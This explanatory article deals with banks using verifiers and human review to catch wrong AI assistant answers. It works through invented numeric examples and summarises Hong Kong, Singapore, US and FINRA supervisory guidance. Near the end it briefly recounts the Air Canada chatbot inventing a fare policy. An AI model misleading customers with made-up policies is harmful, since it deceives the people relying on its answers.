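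An invented example shows how much the reviewers' behaviour matters. A bank's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. Staff read all of them and catch 70% of the errors unaided. The bank then adds a verifier that flags 400 of the 500 errors.

| How staff respond | Flagged errors they fix | Other errors they fix | Wrong answers that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | None flagged | 70% of 500 | 150 |
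| They read everything as carefully as before | 95% of 400 | 70% of 100 | 50 |
| They skim answers the verifier approved | 95% of 400 | 10% of 100 | 110 |
| They also dismiss many alarms | 60% of 400 | 10% of 100 | 250 |

In the last case, customers would have been better off without the verifier.

### What do false alarms do to attention?

People tend to ignore alarms that are usually false. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, people doing another task heard alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most people's response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were true.

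If bank staff behaved this way, the verifier with the higher catch rate could let more errors through. In this example, staff now read only the flagged answers among the same 10,000. Verifier A flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, while Verifier B flags 65% and 1%, respectively.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 1,350 | 420 |
| Share of flags that are true | 30% | 77% |
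| Wrong answers released if staff examine every flag | 100 | 175 |
| Wrong answers released if staff examine only the share that is usually true | 382 | 249 |

The last row assumes that staff randomly choose which flags to examine and approve the rest unread. Real reviewers would probably choose better, but a bank should measure what its staff do before it picks a verifier by its catch rate.

Rare errors are also harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images, similar to airport baggage scans, for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A better generator could plausibly make reviewers worse at catching errors, since it leaves them fewer real errors to find, though reading a paragraph isn't the same as scanning a picture.

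Airport security services deal with this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the scans that staff inspect. A bank could do the same with planted errors. Suppose the verifier holds 1,070 answers, of which 80 are wrong, and the bank adds 120 answers with known mistakes. The share of wrong answers in the queue rises from 7.5% to nearly 17%. If staff find 90 of the 120 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%, and they probably missed about 20 of the 80 real ones. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the catch rate for real errors could be lower. The bank also has to make sure no planted answer reaches a customer.

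### Which answers should go to a person?

RiskTemplate's *LLM Hallucination Risk in Financial Services*, a guide from a company that sells compliance templates, suggests basing the amount of human review on risk. People would review every regulatory filing, suspicious-transaction report and investment recommendation before anyone uses it. They would check 20% to 30% of internal risk assessments and compliance advice, plus any the system flags, and 5% to 10% of document summaries and internal searches. No supervisor requires these percentages, but risk is a sensible starting point for deciding how much to check.

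For a bank's customer assistant, some answers should go to a person whatever the verifier's score:

- advice that depends on the customer's wider circumstances, such as whether to spend her savings on clearing a loan
- decisions that are hard to reverse, such as refusing credit or closing an account
- replies to formal complaints and to customers in arrears, where tone and omissions can do as much harm as a wrong figure
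- questions for which the bank has no current document.

The topic of the question has to trigger this review, rather than the verifier's score, because a wrong answer that the verifier scored highly would skip it. The bank also needs to check how well it recognises these topics, since a customer may ask about fees and mention only in the last line that she has lost her job.

For ordinary questions with a clear source, such as the size of an early-repayment fee, a person can check only the answers that the gate holds. The reviewer then needs the passage, the disputed claim and enough time to compare them. For answers that always go to a person, it seems better for the reviewer to record her own view before she sees the verifier's. This keeps the two checks more independent, and a colleague can then review any disagreement.

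### Why review answers that the verifier released?

If staff see only the held answers, they can't learn what the verifier misses. Suppose the bank updates its generator and the number of wrong answers rises from 500 to 800 in 10,000, but the verifier misses all 300 new errors. The table assumes the verifier still flags 10% of correct answers.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
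| Answers held | 1,350 | 1,320 |
| Share of held answers that are wrong | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answers released | 100 | 400 |
| Errors expected in a random sample of 300 released answers | 3 or 4 | About 14 |

Nothing in the review queue would alert the staff. A sample of 300 released answers probably would, although customers have already received those answers.

Some AI errors get past firms' checks. Gaetano (2026) reports in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* that 84% of executives trust AI's accuracy, while 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the firm. The other 74% may include executives at firms that had no such errors and at firms that never looked for them.

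A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the sample size. Five per cent of 200 summaries is ten, and if all ten are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%. Five per cent of a million answers is 50,000, far more than the bank needs to estimate its overall error rate. RiskTemplate also suggests a minimum of 200 outputs per evaluation, which is more useful.

The bank should draw part of the sample at random from all released answers, add cases from high-risk topics, and weight the results to correct for the added cases. Mixing released and held answers in one queue and hiding the scores keeps reviewers from knowing which answers the verifier approved.

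### What do supervisors in Hong Kong and Singapore ask for?

The HKMA published its "ART" (accountability, resilience and trust) framework for banks' use of AI on 15 October 2026. 卢 reports that the HKMA's deputy chief executive listed clear responsibility and effective human oversight among the things that would let banks benefit from AI while keeping the public's trust. Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026) calls the framework rules, while Wong's article describes it as guidance, so a bank should check the HKMA's own text to see which it is. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reports that the industry welcomed the HKMA's approach but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance.

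Hong Kong's earlier guidelines, from August 2024, cover generative AI that deals with customers. Shen's *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks* describes such guidelines as non-binding. Global Finance's *Hong Kong Bank Regulator Updates GenAI Guidelines* reports that the 2024 guidelines make boards and senior management accountable for decisions that generative AI drives. The guidelines also ask banks to keep a "human in the loop" in the early stages of using generative AI with customers, with a person retaining control and making sure that outputs are accurate and not misleading. The reference to early stages suggests that banks might later rely less on people, but the guidelines set no error rate at which they could do so.

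HKMA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025), a letter to the chief executive of every bank, is also advice. It encourages banks to review the findings of the first sandbox trials, including those on evaluating and monitoring outputs. A toolkit for judging whether a particular use of AI is reliable may be of more practical help. The HKMA is building it with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Saudi Arabia's central bank, and hopes to release it in early 2027, according to 香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026).

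In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. The proposed controls for AI systems include human oversight, testing and monitoring. MAS then released the MindForge toolkit, which it developed with 24 financial institutions. According to QA Financial, the toolkit's handbook covers oversight, risk management, controls over the life of a system, and the resources that support them. The handbook offers practical advice, and the guidelines it follows were still proposals when it came out. Even final MAS guidelines don't have the force of law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

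A bank that followed the handbook would have to identify its uses of AI, assess how much each one matters and monitor them all. It would struggle to justify exempting from these steps a verifier that decides which answers customers see.

### Does a verifier count as a model that the bank must validate?

US supervisors come closest to answering this question. For fifteen years, their main text on model risk was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). RiskTemplate's guide, which still applies SR 11-7 to language models, is out of date on this point.

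The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, but the guidance still covers other kinds of AI. The agencies don't mention verifiers, so the answers below are inferences from these definitions.

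| Type of check | Does the US guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| Entailment classifier that gives a score, such as HHEM | Probably, because it produces a statistical estimate and doesn't generate text |
| LLM judge | No, because it is generative AI |
| Generative model trained to answer only yes or no, such as the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck | Unclear |
| Recalculating a growth rate or applying a fixed rule | No, because it is arithmetic or a fixed rule |

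A bank could take its verifier outside the guidance by replacing a small classifier with an LLM judge, even though the judge may be harder to test. The bank would gain little, because the agencies still expect it to determine the right controls through its own risk management for systems the guidance doesn't cover.

The guidance is advisory even where it applies, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages model risk so badly that its practices become unsafe or unsound. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

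A US bank is probably under no binding duty to validate its verifier as a model, but it would be unwise not to. The guidance describes the work well. Before first use, the bank would examine the verifier's design and assumptions and test it on data not used to build it. It would then compare the verifier's verdicts with what turned out to be true, which for a release gate means having experts check samples of both held and released answers. It would repeat the comparison when products, customers or data change. If a vendor won't reveal how its verifier works, the bank still has to find out how well it performs.

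The agencies also warn in the guidance that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk. A bank would do this if it used a classifier built for news summaries to check company filings. They also ask banks to consider risks that models share because they rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. A generator and a verifier that both read an outdated fee schedule would share such a risk, although the guidance doesn't cover the generator.

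The position may change. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

### May a verifier replace human review?

None of these supervisors gives a general rule on whether a person must also check each answer. The US guidance calls for "effective challenge", in which people with enough expertise, independence and authority question a model and can get it changed. That requires people to scrutinise the verifier, but not to read every answer it passes. Hong Kong emphasises human oversight, but likewise seems to allow a verifier to release routine answers automatically, as long as people supervise it and can intervene.

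FINRA's Rule 2210 requires US broker-dealers to have a qualified principal, a senior person registered with FINRA, approve most written communications that go to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A verifier can screen a draft newsletter, but it can't give this approval. Individual chat replies usually fall under Rule 3110 instead, which requires the firm to supervise them but doesn't require a principal to approve each one in advance.

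In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA reminded firms that use generative AI in their supervision to address the model's reliability and accuracy in their procedures. A firm that uses an LLM judge to supervise chat replies would therefore have to show why it trusts the judge, even though the banking agencies' guidance excludes generative AI. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA also suggests that firms consider having people review outputs and check regularly for errors, but the report creates no new requirements.

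A bank remains responsible for what customers are told, whatever it automates. Raymond Chan, the HKMA's executive director for enforcement, said in 2026 that the HKMA will never accept the excuse that a machine caused the problems it finds in a bank's internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada liable for a bereavement-fare policy that its chatbot had invented, although the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told the customer. A bank would probably do no better by arguing that its verifier had approved the answer.
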